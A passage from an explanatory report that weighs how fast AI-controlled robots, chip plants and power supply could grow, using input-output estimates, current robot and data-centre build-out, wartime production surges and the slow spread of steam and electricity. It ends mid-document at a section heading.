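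Binder's result of about a year appears to support Forethought's first method, but the two calculations are not fully independent, because Forethought credits Binder as one of the people who suggested that method. His tables also include the mines, power stations and infrastructure that a comparison limited to manufacturing leaves out. Forethought's appendix ends more cautiously than its main text, with an initial doubling time of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

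Growth would then speed up if robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time total production doubles. Forethought uses such records to estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The number of robots would rise 512-fold in a little over five years, compared with nine years if every doubling took a year.

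In the third stage, nanotechnology, tiny machines build things on a very small scale. Smaller objects are quicker to build, and Forethought uses the fastest-breeding animals as a guide to how fast such machines could ultimately multiply. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but not that machines able to make steel or computer chips could do the same. Forethought also warns that a single essential kind of equipment could hold back all the others if its cost fell slowly.

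### Why factories would follow software

Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. Mental tasks are easier to automate because they produce plenty of documents and recordings that AI can learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. The research tasks needed to improve AI are also less varied than the physical jobs in an economy.

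A company that has trained a better AI model can run millions of copies almost immediately, but one that has designed a perfect robot needs years to make millions of them. The underlying technologies also improve at different speeds. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, while robots take between one and four years.

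This order also affects research outside AI. Forethought points out that some fields might not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun, because they lack the physical equipment for their experiments. Industrial growth would in turn ease the shortage of computing power in the software loop.

### Can machines do all the physical work?

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, since those jobs require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He also considers the hardware good enough, and argues that the machines have lacked a cheap and skilled controller. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later performed surgery and built underwater structures by remote control.

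These examples are better evidence that machines can do such work than that they can do it cheaply. Binder notes that remote control was worth the expense only where a person could not be present. His central estimate assumes that each robot works nearly every hour of the year, and a robot that was often slow or broken would do less for the same money. A robot that does a tenth of the work costs ten times as much per job, so the test with tenfold costs gives a rough idea of the effect. Output would still double in about two years, provided that the robots could do every necessary job.

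An economy that only has to make more machines needs miners, builders, machinists and electricians, but not teachers or babysitters. Binder dismisses the objection that some human services will always stay expensive, because those services do not stop physical production from expanding.

### Fixed methods and hidden shortages

Binder's main calculation makes the mostly cautious assumption that every industry keeps its 2017 methods. When he allows industries to choose other existing or historical methods, output can double every four to eight months. Automated companies could do without offices, canteens and payroll departments. They could also build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because equipment that lasts 30 years is of little use in an economy that outgrows it in two or three.

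Cheap robots would also make some old methods attractive again. A steel mill of 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less plant and machinery for each tonne of steel. By the same calculation, the fastest possible growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies have spent decades replacing workers with expensive machines. Binder warns that several of these adjustments are uncertain.

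In another respect, the assumption may be too generous. Even 400 industries are broad averages, which can conceal a shortage of one essential product. In a comment on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that advanced computer chips could become the main bottleneck, because the industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the plant and that companies could make up for long waits by expanding earlier. But he also said that he had not investigated the question in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. Chips could still be a bottleneck despite their small share of the cost, because a robot can't work without its chip.

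### Delays, land and permits

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. In the example with 83 cents of new plant per dollar, the doubling time rises from 10 months to about 14 if new plant takes half a year to come into use, and to about 22 if it takes two years. Making the plant twice as productive would halve the doubling time to 5 months with no delay, but with a two-year delay it would shorten it by only about a third, to 15 months.

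Binder counts delays from the start of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The calculation with a doubling time of four to eight months goes further by excluding all regulatory delay and time spent in order queues. For a transformer with a two-year backlog, it includes only the time needed to build one.

According to Forethought's summary of the interview with Moorhouse, output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. The tables partly support this. If buildings took two years to come into use, output would still double in about a year and a half, assuming plant ran day and night and all output was reinvested. A limit on the number of permits would slow growth much more than a long wait for approval, because companies that know how long approval takes can apply years ahead. If a government approved the same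 number of sites every year, growth would become linear instead of exponential.

Land raises a similar problem. The calculation treats suitable sites as free and unlimited because no industry makes land. That assumption seems reasonable for the first few doublings if governments are willing to release land, but much less reasonable if companies need sites that already have water, roads and a grid connection.

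Binder thinks regulation would slow the build-out but probably could not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbour would collect the profits, and if one country refused them, a rival would soon have far more industry. With output doubling every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. This account of the incentives is plausible, but input-output tables provide no evidence that governments would act on them.

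### Ore and energy

Mining accounts for about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would slow growth very little. Binder estimates that the likely decline in metal ores over the first several doublings would lengthen the doubling time by only about a week.

Copper is the most serious constraint among the metals. Miners worked ore containing about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's plant would require mining about as much again. At one doubling a year, the economy would grow tenfold in a little over three years. Miners would then have to use ore with about 0.15% copper, and extracting a tonne would take more than three times as much plant. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract them jumps by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Companies could replace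 copper with aluminium in most electrical uses, though motors and cables would be bulkier.

Oil would run short sooner, because the world has already extracted about half of what it can recover, and building five times as much plant as exists today with current methods would take more than what remains. Gas and coal could last much longer, but burning them would severely damage the climate. With plant running day and night, output would double in about 1.4 years if nuclear power replaced fossil fuels and in about 1.5 years if solar panels and batteries did, compared with 0.9 years on today's energy supply. The solar figure assumes batteries that can supply power for four hours, and Binder agreed with a reader that this is not enough for a reliable supply. Scarce resources would therefore slow an industrial explosion and eventually end it, but they probably wouldn't prevent the first few doublings.

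### Who would buy the output

One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. The first few doublings of output could go toward raising living standards around the world. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

After that, growth would depend on what the owners wanted. Another reader replied that automated factories can expand without consumers, as they would on an empty planet, and that arms races have no natural limit. The first reader answered that this describes a few special situations, not how an economy normally works. Binder expects competition to keep investment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 80% a year and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years.

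But people build factories today because they expect someone to want the products, and if owners stopped expecting this, they would invest less. Growth would then slow well before it reached any physical limit. This makes a few doublings more plausible than ten or twenty.

### The last tasks

Machines may also learn nearly all physical tasks, but not all. Binder replies that workers freed from the other tasks could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the last tasks.

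Binder's calculation is closer to the "weak links" argument of Jones and Tonetti than it may appear. The weak-links formula gives Binder's factor of 20 if no task can substitute for another, and a limit of about 72-fold with the elasticity of substitution of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. Both approaches therefore allow enormous growth once machines do 95% of the work, and the disagreement is again over how long it would take to get there.

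Binder's answer also requires millions of people to move into the remaining jobs. They could learn simple jobs quickly, such as feeding cables through walls. But if the jobs took years of training, as maintaining chip-making equipment does, output would stall long before it had grown twentyfold.

Past productivity growth can't settle this question, because it came from a different source. Jones and Tonetti find that automating a task does not immediately raise productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. In Binder's calculation the machines never improve, and output grows only because there are more of them.

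Binder also argues that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it, and that a few years' delay matters little when the date of AGI is uncertain by decades. This is right about when the explosion would happen, but slow adoption would also make it less sharp. If companies took 20 years to go from automating half of physical work to nearly all of it, the rise in output would be spread over those 20 years.

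This process may be measurable as it happens. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* proposes tracking how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital rather than labour across its whole supply chain. Suppose the maker of a $100 machine pays $30 in wages, keeps $20 as the return on its plant and spends $50 on parts, and the price of the parts is split equally between labour and capital. Capital then receives $45 of the $100. In a fully automated supply chain it would receive all of it, so a steep rise in capital's share in the industries that make machinery, metals and power equipment would suggest that Binder's conditions were getting closer. Higher profit margins could also raise that share, so it would need to be checked against employment in those industries.

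## How fast robots, chips and power are being built

Binder's doubling times describe an economy in which machines already do all the work. Factories, chip plants and power lines still depend on people, so their current growth can't confirm or refute those figures. That growth does show how quickly industry responds to a sudden jump in demand, such as AI companies' demand for chips and electricity.

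### Robots made so far

The table's estimates of robot production come from Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), which covers five kinds of robot.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
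| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Their average doubling time of about three years matches the simple mean of these five figures, but the figures vary too much for the mean to describe any of them well. Robotic arms, which mostly go to electronics and car factories, are growing slowest. Humanoids are growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

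Humanoid production has kept growing at about the same pace. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (Vedomosti, 2026). If the last quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of about seven months since 2025. But estimates for the first half of the year differ by about a factor of two. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a little over 22,000, while the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

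The number of robots is also a poor measure of the work they do. The Chinese company PrimeBOT went from 5,000 robots to 10,000 in two weeks, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, but these are personal robots that cost about $3,000. Vedomosti reports that shops, amusement parks and public transport drove most of the growth in humanoids, while factories and warehouses are still mainly experimenting with them.

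Tesla began making its Optimus humanoid in autumn 2026, after it stopped producing two car models and converted their assembly areas. Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, but Tesla will keep this year's robots in-house for testing and data collection, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. He has warned investors that production will grow slowly at first and that reliability is still a central obstacle.

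### How well robots do unstructured work

Robots work best where people can arrange the surroundings for them or where small errors do no harm. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed the best robots available in February 2026 on 14 tasks, including these five:

| Task | Stage | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Commercial use | Over 99% | Close to human |
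| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Works in the laboratory | About 95% | 4 times slower |
| Folding laundry | Works in the laboratory | 95% for T-shirts, 75% for jeans | 5 to 10 times slower, or worse |
| Opening a lock with a key | Severe limits in the laboratory | About 52% across a set of similarly hard tasks | 5 times slower |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Only fragments demonstrated | Unknown | Unknown |

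Robots can make up for some of their slowness by working 20 hours a day. Even at a quarter of human speed, a robot would do five hours' worth of a person's work in that time. The bigger problem is getting robots to handle objects and places that were not in their training. The robot with the key, for example, turned it the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its makers had trained it on those particular locks. But there are exceptions, such as one company's robots, which have folded unfamiliar clothes and tidied bedrooms in homes they had never seen.

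Construction combines most of these difficulties, because a building site changes every day. Robots there mostly handle single steps, such as bricklaying, demolition or surveying. This matters for an industrial explosion because Binder's fastest-growing economy depends heavily on construction.

### A sudden jump in demand for robots

Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand jumped at the end of 2027. They assume that people still run the factories and that money is plentiful.

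Manufacturers would first have to wait for new factories. Building one in China takes 6 to 9 months at best and usually 10 to 12, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Finding enough workers looks easier. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

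The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The simple humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs and four cycloidal reducers for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. Either supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the number made in 2025, but only if no other industry used any. Musk's target of 20,000 a week is about a million a year, twice that limit. Tesla's hands have roughly 50 actuators (motorised joints) each, and if other companies adopted such complex hands, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

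But manufacturers can expand the supply of reducers much more easily than that of advanced chips. Reducers need accuracy to within micrometres instead of nanometres, and making them doesn't require clean rooms. Companies' current plans suggest output will be about four times today's by 2030, and Denain and Rivière think a jump in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Making 5 to 10 million is plausible, and anything above 15 million would take unusual luck. To reach the plausible range from about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, production would have to double every six to eight months.

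Even so, the robots would at first add little to the world's labour. If each worked three times as many hours as a person, at the same speed, 10 million robots would do the work of 30 million people, less than 1% of the world's workforce. After three more doublings, each year's production would do the work of nearly 7%. The estimates don't include robots helping to build factories and make parts, which could shorten the later doublings.

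### What wartime production shows

Denain and Rivière looked at earlier shocks in other industries to judge how much a jump in demand speeds up production. The table gives the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
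| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65-fold |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7-fold |

Dividing the second figure by the first gives the speedup in growth, which was about 2.2 times for fighter planes. In the cases they consider most comparable, it was between 1.4 and 2.2 times. They then apply this range to four-legged robots. Production of these robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a similar shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, or a doubling every five to seven months.

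This is a rough guide, because the speed-ups in the table range from 1.2 for drones to more than 4 for synthetic rubber, and the result depends on which cases count as comparable. Cheap, capable robots might attract more investment than any of these products did, but private companies can't order other industries to give up resources, as wartime governments could.

The American aircraft industry shows how much that power helped. It delivered about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Output rose sixteenfold in four years, or an average of one doubling a year. But growth slowed over that time, with output more than tripling in the first year and rising only about 12% in the last.

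Much of this growth used existing workers and plant. In 1940 about one American worker in seven was unemployed, counting people on government relief projects, and by 1944 almost none were. The government stopped civilian car production in early 1942, and car companies put their machine tools, engineers and suppliers to work on aircraft, engines and tanks. The government also paid for much of the new plant and promised to buy what it produced, so companies could expand without worrying about demand.

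Total American output rose by only about three quarters over the same four years. Output of a single product can therefore grow much faster than the economy as a whole, because workers and materials move to it from other industries. Robot makers could take over car plants in the same way, and Tesla has already converted some of its own. But they would have fewer unemployed people to hire than manufacturers had in 1940, unless AI had first put many office workers out of a job.

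### Chips and memory

A chip plant takes much longer to build than a robot factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, started building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production about three and a half years later, in late 2024. Its first plant in Japan took a little over two and a half years. AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory, and SK Hynix, one of the main suppliers, expects the current memory shortage to last through 2030. SK Hynix profits from high prices, so it isn't a neutral forecaster, but memory plants started now will also take years to produce anything.

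The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, as Forethought estimates, better chips contribute about 1.4-fold growth a year, and spending on chips has to grow about 2.3-fold a year to make up the rest.

Chipmakers can meet such demand for a while without building plants equally fast, by giving AI a larger share of what they already make. If AI used a tenth of the output of the world's advanced chip plants, its share could double three times, to 80%, leaving little more to take from phones, computers and cars. At 2.3-fold growth a year, this would take about two and a half years, roughly as long as building a new plant. The growth could therefore continue without a break, but only if chipmakers began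 building long before they ran out of capacity to divert.

Money could run short too. The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). If that grew 2.3-fold a year, it would exceed $4 trillion by 2028. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI investment could "run out of GDP", meaning that the economy would grow too slowly to keep paying for it. Recent growth in computing capacity shows that suppliers can respond quickly to demand, but several of the methods they have used will work for only a few more years.

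### Grid connections and permits

Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. The typical American power plant that opened in 2023 had applied for a grid connection almost five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Data centres and other large customers also have to wait while engineers study their effect on the grid and utilities build lines and substations.

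By August 2026, companies had asked to connect more than 1,800 projects to the Texas grid, about 90% of them data centres. Together they would use 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. Much of this demand is speculative, since companies can file duplicate requests for the same project. When the grid operator, ERCOT, sorted the requests in September, it conditionally placed only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

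By then, political decisions had added another delay. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect. In response, ERCOT paused its first group study of large customers and stopped approving data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. The regulator resumed normal reviews in mid-November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause. The delay may continue after the audit. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election, has promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers agree on stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

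Local opposition has also stopped many data center projects. The research service Heatmap Pro counted two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Random Lengths News reports that by early October 2026, Heatmap Pro's total for that year had reached at least $260 billion in canceled planned investment, about half of it in the third quarter.

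Other counts differ widely. Fortune (2026) counts 48 projects in 2025 instead of 25, but includes those that opponents had only stalled. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in the third quarter of 2026 at $64 billion, half of Heatmap Pro's figure. Many developers never disclose a project's expected cost, so any dollar total is partly a guess.

These totals also overstate the loss of computing power. Developers usually cancel before building anything, while they are still buying land or seeking planning approval, according to the Uptime Institute (2026). They can often try again elsewhere, and the chips can go to another site. Cancelling a $10 billion project might therefore cause a year's delay at one location rather than the loss of $10 billion of computing. Some projects go ahead despite opposition. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion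 data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents had voted against it.

A company that has a building and its own power can open a data centre quickly. xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024 by fitting out an empty factory. At a much larger campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle had taken delivery of six of eight buildings by September 2026, a little over two years after construction began. Epoch AI estimates that those six can use 618 megawatts, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). Kern finds that the Texan projects now being built tend to have a committed customer and their own electricity supply, such as the off-grid power plant that Chevron is planning for Microsoft.

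Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it needs turbines, fuel and often a pollution permit. xAI's Colossus 2 ran on 59 gas turbines without permits, and Amazon has approval for a 35-turbine plant that could become the largest single source of carbon dioxide in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Such pollution has become another cause of protest, so a company that builds its own power plant to save time may make its next project harder to approve.

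### Which limits more intelligence could relax

These delays have three kinds of cause. Limits of nature come from physics, chemistry and biology, such as how long a material takes to wear out. Limits of lead time come from work that people know how to do but can't finish quickly. Limits of choice come from decisions that voters, officials or owners have made and could change. The times in the table are judgements based on the lead times above, and they assume AI much more capable than today's.

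| What causes the delay | Kind of limit | What more intelligence could do | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear tests on new robot parts | Nature | Reduce the number of tests | Each remaining round still takes weeks or months |
| Supply of precision reducers | Lead time | Design robots that need fewer, and better gear factories | One to three years |
| Robot factories | Lead time | Plan conversions and avoid mistakes | Six months or more |
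| Chip and memory plants | Lead time | Get more work out of existing chips | Days to months for software, years for new plants |
| Grid connections | Lead time and choice | Speed up studies and move demand away from peak hours | Months for studies, years for new lines |
| Permits and local opposition | Choice | Improve designs and offers to residents | Whenever people agree |

Robots' lack of skill fits none of these groups because it is mainly a lack of knowledge, and it is the limit that intelligence could ease fastest. If Binder is right that robots mainly lack a skilled controller, existing ones could become far more useful very quickly. In support of this view, a reader commenting on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* notes that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours.

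The article argues that even with better control, robots would still be unable to do some jobs because their hardware is too crude. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while two of the robot hands it describes have 17 and 94 sensors. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, compared with 9 for a hand built by NASA and 4 for a leading commercial one. Researchers are trying out artificial muscles, electronic skin and magnetic gears to close these gaps. AI could suggest better materials and arrangements, but someone would still have to make each one and test whether it survived a month of hard use. Both arguments can be right, since better control might quickly open up warehouse work and much of assembly, while jobs that depend on a sensitive touch would still need several rounds of new hardware.

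Lead times are harder to shorten, but companies can start expanding earlier. If forecasts convinced investors that capable robots were two years away, gear makers could expand before the robots were ready, and the pause in 2028 that Denain and Rivière expect would mostly disappear. The risk is that a company that builds too early will own idle factories. Tesla is taking this risk on a small scale by setting up production lines for a robot that isn't yet reliable.

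Greater intelligence may help least with limits that people choose to impose. In a poll cited by Random Lengths News, 75% of Americans said in August 2026 that they would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier they had been about evenly split, so opposition grew quickly while AI was also improving quickly. A government that saw AI as essential to national survival could override such opposition within weeks, much as the American government stopped car production in 1942, but it could also halt construction just as quickly.

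## What earlier technologies show about the speed of change

Growth in world output has sped up sharply before. Output took many centuries to double in the farming era but only a few decades in the last hundred years. The technologies behind the later speed-up, such as steam and electricity, took decades to raise productivity noticeably. This history makes another break more plausible, though the delays are a reason to doubt that it would come soon after AI works.

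### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes economic history as a short series of "growth modes". Within each mode, output doubles at a roughly constant interval until a much faster mode takes over. He gives rounded figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
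| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

If a new mode brought a speed-up in the same range, output would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's own forecast is faster, at a week to a month, which fits the preferred model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). That model puts the underlying doubling time of industry at 6.3 years, a pace the economy has not yet reached. Hanson thinks the most likely cause of such a speed-up would be machines that replace human labour, since no improvement confined to one small sector could have so large an effect.

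Two past transitions are a very small sample, and they are especially weak evidence about timing. Output doubled about nine times in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so by that count the next mode is already overdue. Hanson also fitted his models to data up to 1900 and compared their predictions with what followed. One predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred model predicted only 22-fold. He also knew how the century had turned out when he chose the models.

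The early data are poor, as Hanson says in *Testing My Growth Model*. His series has 54 points covering two million years, and only two fall before 10,000 BC. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population. Many of the population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) concludes that for most countries the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones preferred their world total for AD 1 partly because it fitted an exponential curve. The steady growth Hanson finds in the farming era is therefore partly an assumption built into the data.

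We can be more confident about the average growth rate than about whether growth was steady. If the population estimate for the start of the farming era were off by a factor of two, there would have been six or eight doublings instead of seven, and the average doubling time would be about 1,050 or 800 years instead of 900. Both are still far longer than 15 years.

Other researchers see one continuous acceleration instead of separate modes. Open Philanthropy points out that the larger the economy has become, the faster it has grown on average. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the first five doublings after AD 1 take 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, which looks more gradual than a jump from 900 years to 15. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* built a model of this kind, in which the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B, and estimates B at about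 0.55. At that value, an economy ten times larger grows about 3.5 times as fast. Any B above zero eventually leads to infinite output, as does a return to research above 1.

Such curves have failed when people took them literally. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published one in *Science* that reached an infinite human population on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s. The commenter also accepts that growth may speed up in episodes, but notes that this makes another explosion no less likely, because Hanson's episodes suggest one too.

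Hanson's model also estimates how suddenly each mode took over. It combines the old and new economies with a substitution formula like the one for thinking and computing power:

output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the old and new economies add up. If a is higher, the new economy replaces the old and the switch is sharp, while if it is near zero, each makes the other more useful and the switch is slow. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for industry, which made farms more productive. The farming estimate depends on the weakest data, but the distinction matters for AI, which could either replace workers or make them more productive.

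### A gradual Industrial Revolution

Britain's Industrial Revolution left much better records, and they make it look less like a break. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts compiled the following growth rates, in per cent a year, in Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*:

| Period | Output per hour worked | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
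| 1760–1780 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.06 | 1.34 |
| 1950–1973 | 3.74 | 2.44 |

Output per hour rose by only about a fifth between 1760 and 1830, a period that includes James Watt's steam engine and the first cotton mills. It nearly doubled in the next 43 years. Someone who worked from 1800 to 1830 would have seen a rise of about 9%.

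Historians used to believe in a sudden take-off. In the early 1980s, the standard estimate of total factor productivity growth for 1801–1830 was 1.3% a year, about seven times the present figure. It relied on earlier work that used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into real output. However, the present figures use data on working hours that Crafts considers unreliable.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) also finds slow growth, using a different method. It estimates English productivity from wages, allowing for the effect of plagues on population. It finds no growth before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. By these estimates, productivity had been growing for more than a century and a half before Watt patented his engine in 1769.

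This is consistent with Hanson, who allows a few centuries for the switch to industry. A change that takes 200 years looks abrupt on a chart covering 7,000 years, though hardly anyone living through it could have measured it. But the next transition need not take centuries. Hanson points out that each past switch took much less time than the economy had previously taken to double. By that rule, a switch away from an economy that doubles every 15 years would take well under 15 years.

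### Why steam took so long

Steam contributed little to productivity growth at first because the early engines were expensive to run and suited few uses. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, calculates that stationary steam engines added about 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Steam did not supply as much power as water wheels until 1830. Its largest effect on growth came about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

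Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. High-pressure engines had cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and to 2 pounds by the early twentieth. The yearly cost of a horsepower fell from about £33 in 1760 to £20 in 1800, did not fall in the next 30 years, and reached £4 in 1910, an eightfold fall in 150 years. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of AI performance has lately fallen at least ninefold in a single year, so cost should delay AI much less than it delayed steam.

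Steam may have mattered more for its later effects than for its immediate ones. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was "the invention of a new method of invention", rather than fast productivity growth in the short run. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) expects AI to be another such method, which would fit the claim that AI speeds up research in general. But it also expects the full benefits to come only after firms have reorganised.

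### Electric motors and factory layout

Electricity is the standard example of a technology whose effects were delayed by the need for reorganisation. Inventors made usable light bulbs by 1879, and the first power stations opened in New York and London soon afterwards. Within a few years, electric motors were driving machines in factories. Yet David (1990) found that in 1899 motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took about two more decades to reach 50%. By 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory, motors supplied about 78% of factory power (Devine, 1983).

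A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long steel shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to the machines. According to History News Network, machines that needed the most power had to be near the engine, so owners built on several floors around it. At first, many factories replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but left the work organised as before.

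The larger gain came when each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work required, usually in a cheaper single-storey building, and stop one without stopping the others. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine judges that getting more output from the same capital and labour mattered more than saving energy. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the resulting acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, more than three decades after the first factory motors. In those years, productivity growth rose in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries.

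Engineers had foreseen much of this by 1900, so a lack of ideas doesn't fully explain the delay. Factories built for steam still worked, and few owners wanted to demolish a profitable building. The new layout therefore spread mainly as companies built new factories.

Computers took less time than steam to raise productivity growth. Crafts cites estimates that information technology added about 0.7 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth in 1974–1990 and 1.8 points in 1996–2001. Stationary steam engines never added more than about 0.14 points a year in any period he studied, though that figure excludes railways and steamships.

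### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a company adopts a technology with many uses, it has to redesign its processes, retrain staff and develop new products. This work is an investment, but national statistics mostly don't count its results as output.

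Take a company with 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the business around a new technology. From the third year, all 100 make goods again and each produces 15% more.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Value of the redesign work, at cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Output including that work | 100 | 100 | 115 |
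| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the workers produce as much value as before. In the third year it jumps by 28%, while the real improvement is 15%. If many companies reorganised at the same time, the change would not show up in official statistics at first, and would then look sharper than it was.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from stock market values, because investors pay more for companies that have made it. They calculate that counting the hidden investment related to computers and software would raise the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

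Weak productivity figures in the early years of AI would therefore be poor evidence that it doesn't work. They wouldn't be evidence that it works either, because a company that reorganises around a useless technology goes through the same dip without the later rise. The theory also doesn't predict how long the dip lasts, which depends on how quickly companies can reorganise.

### How soon countries adopt new technologies

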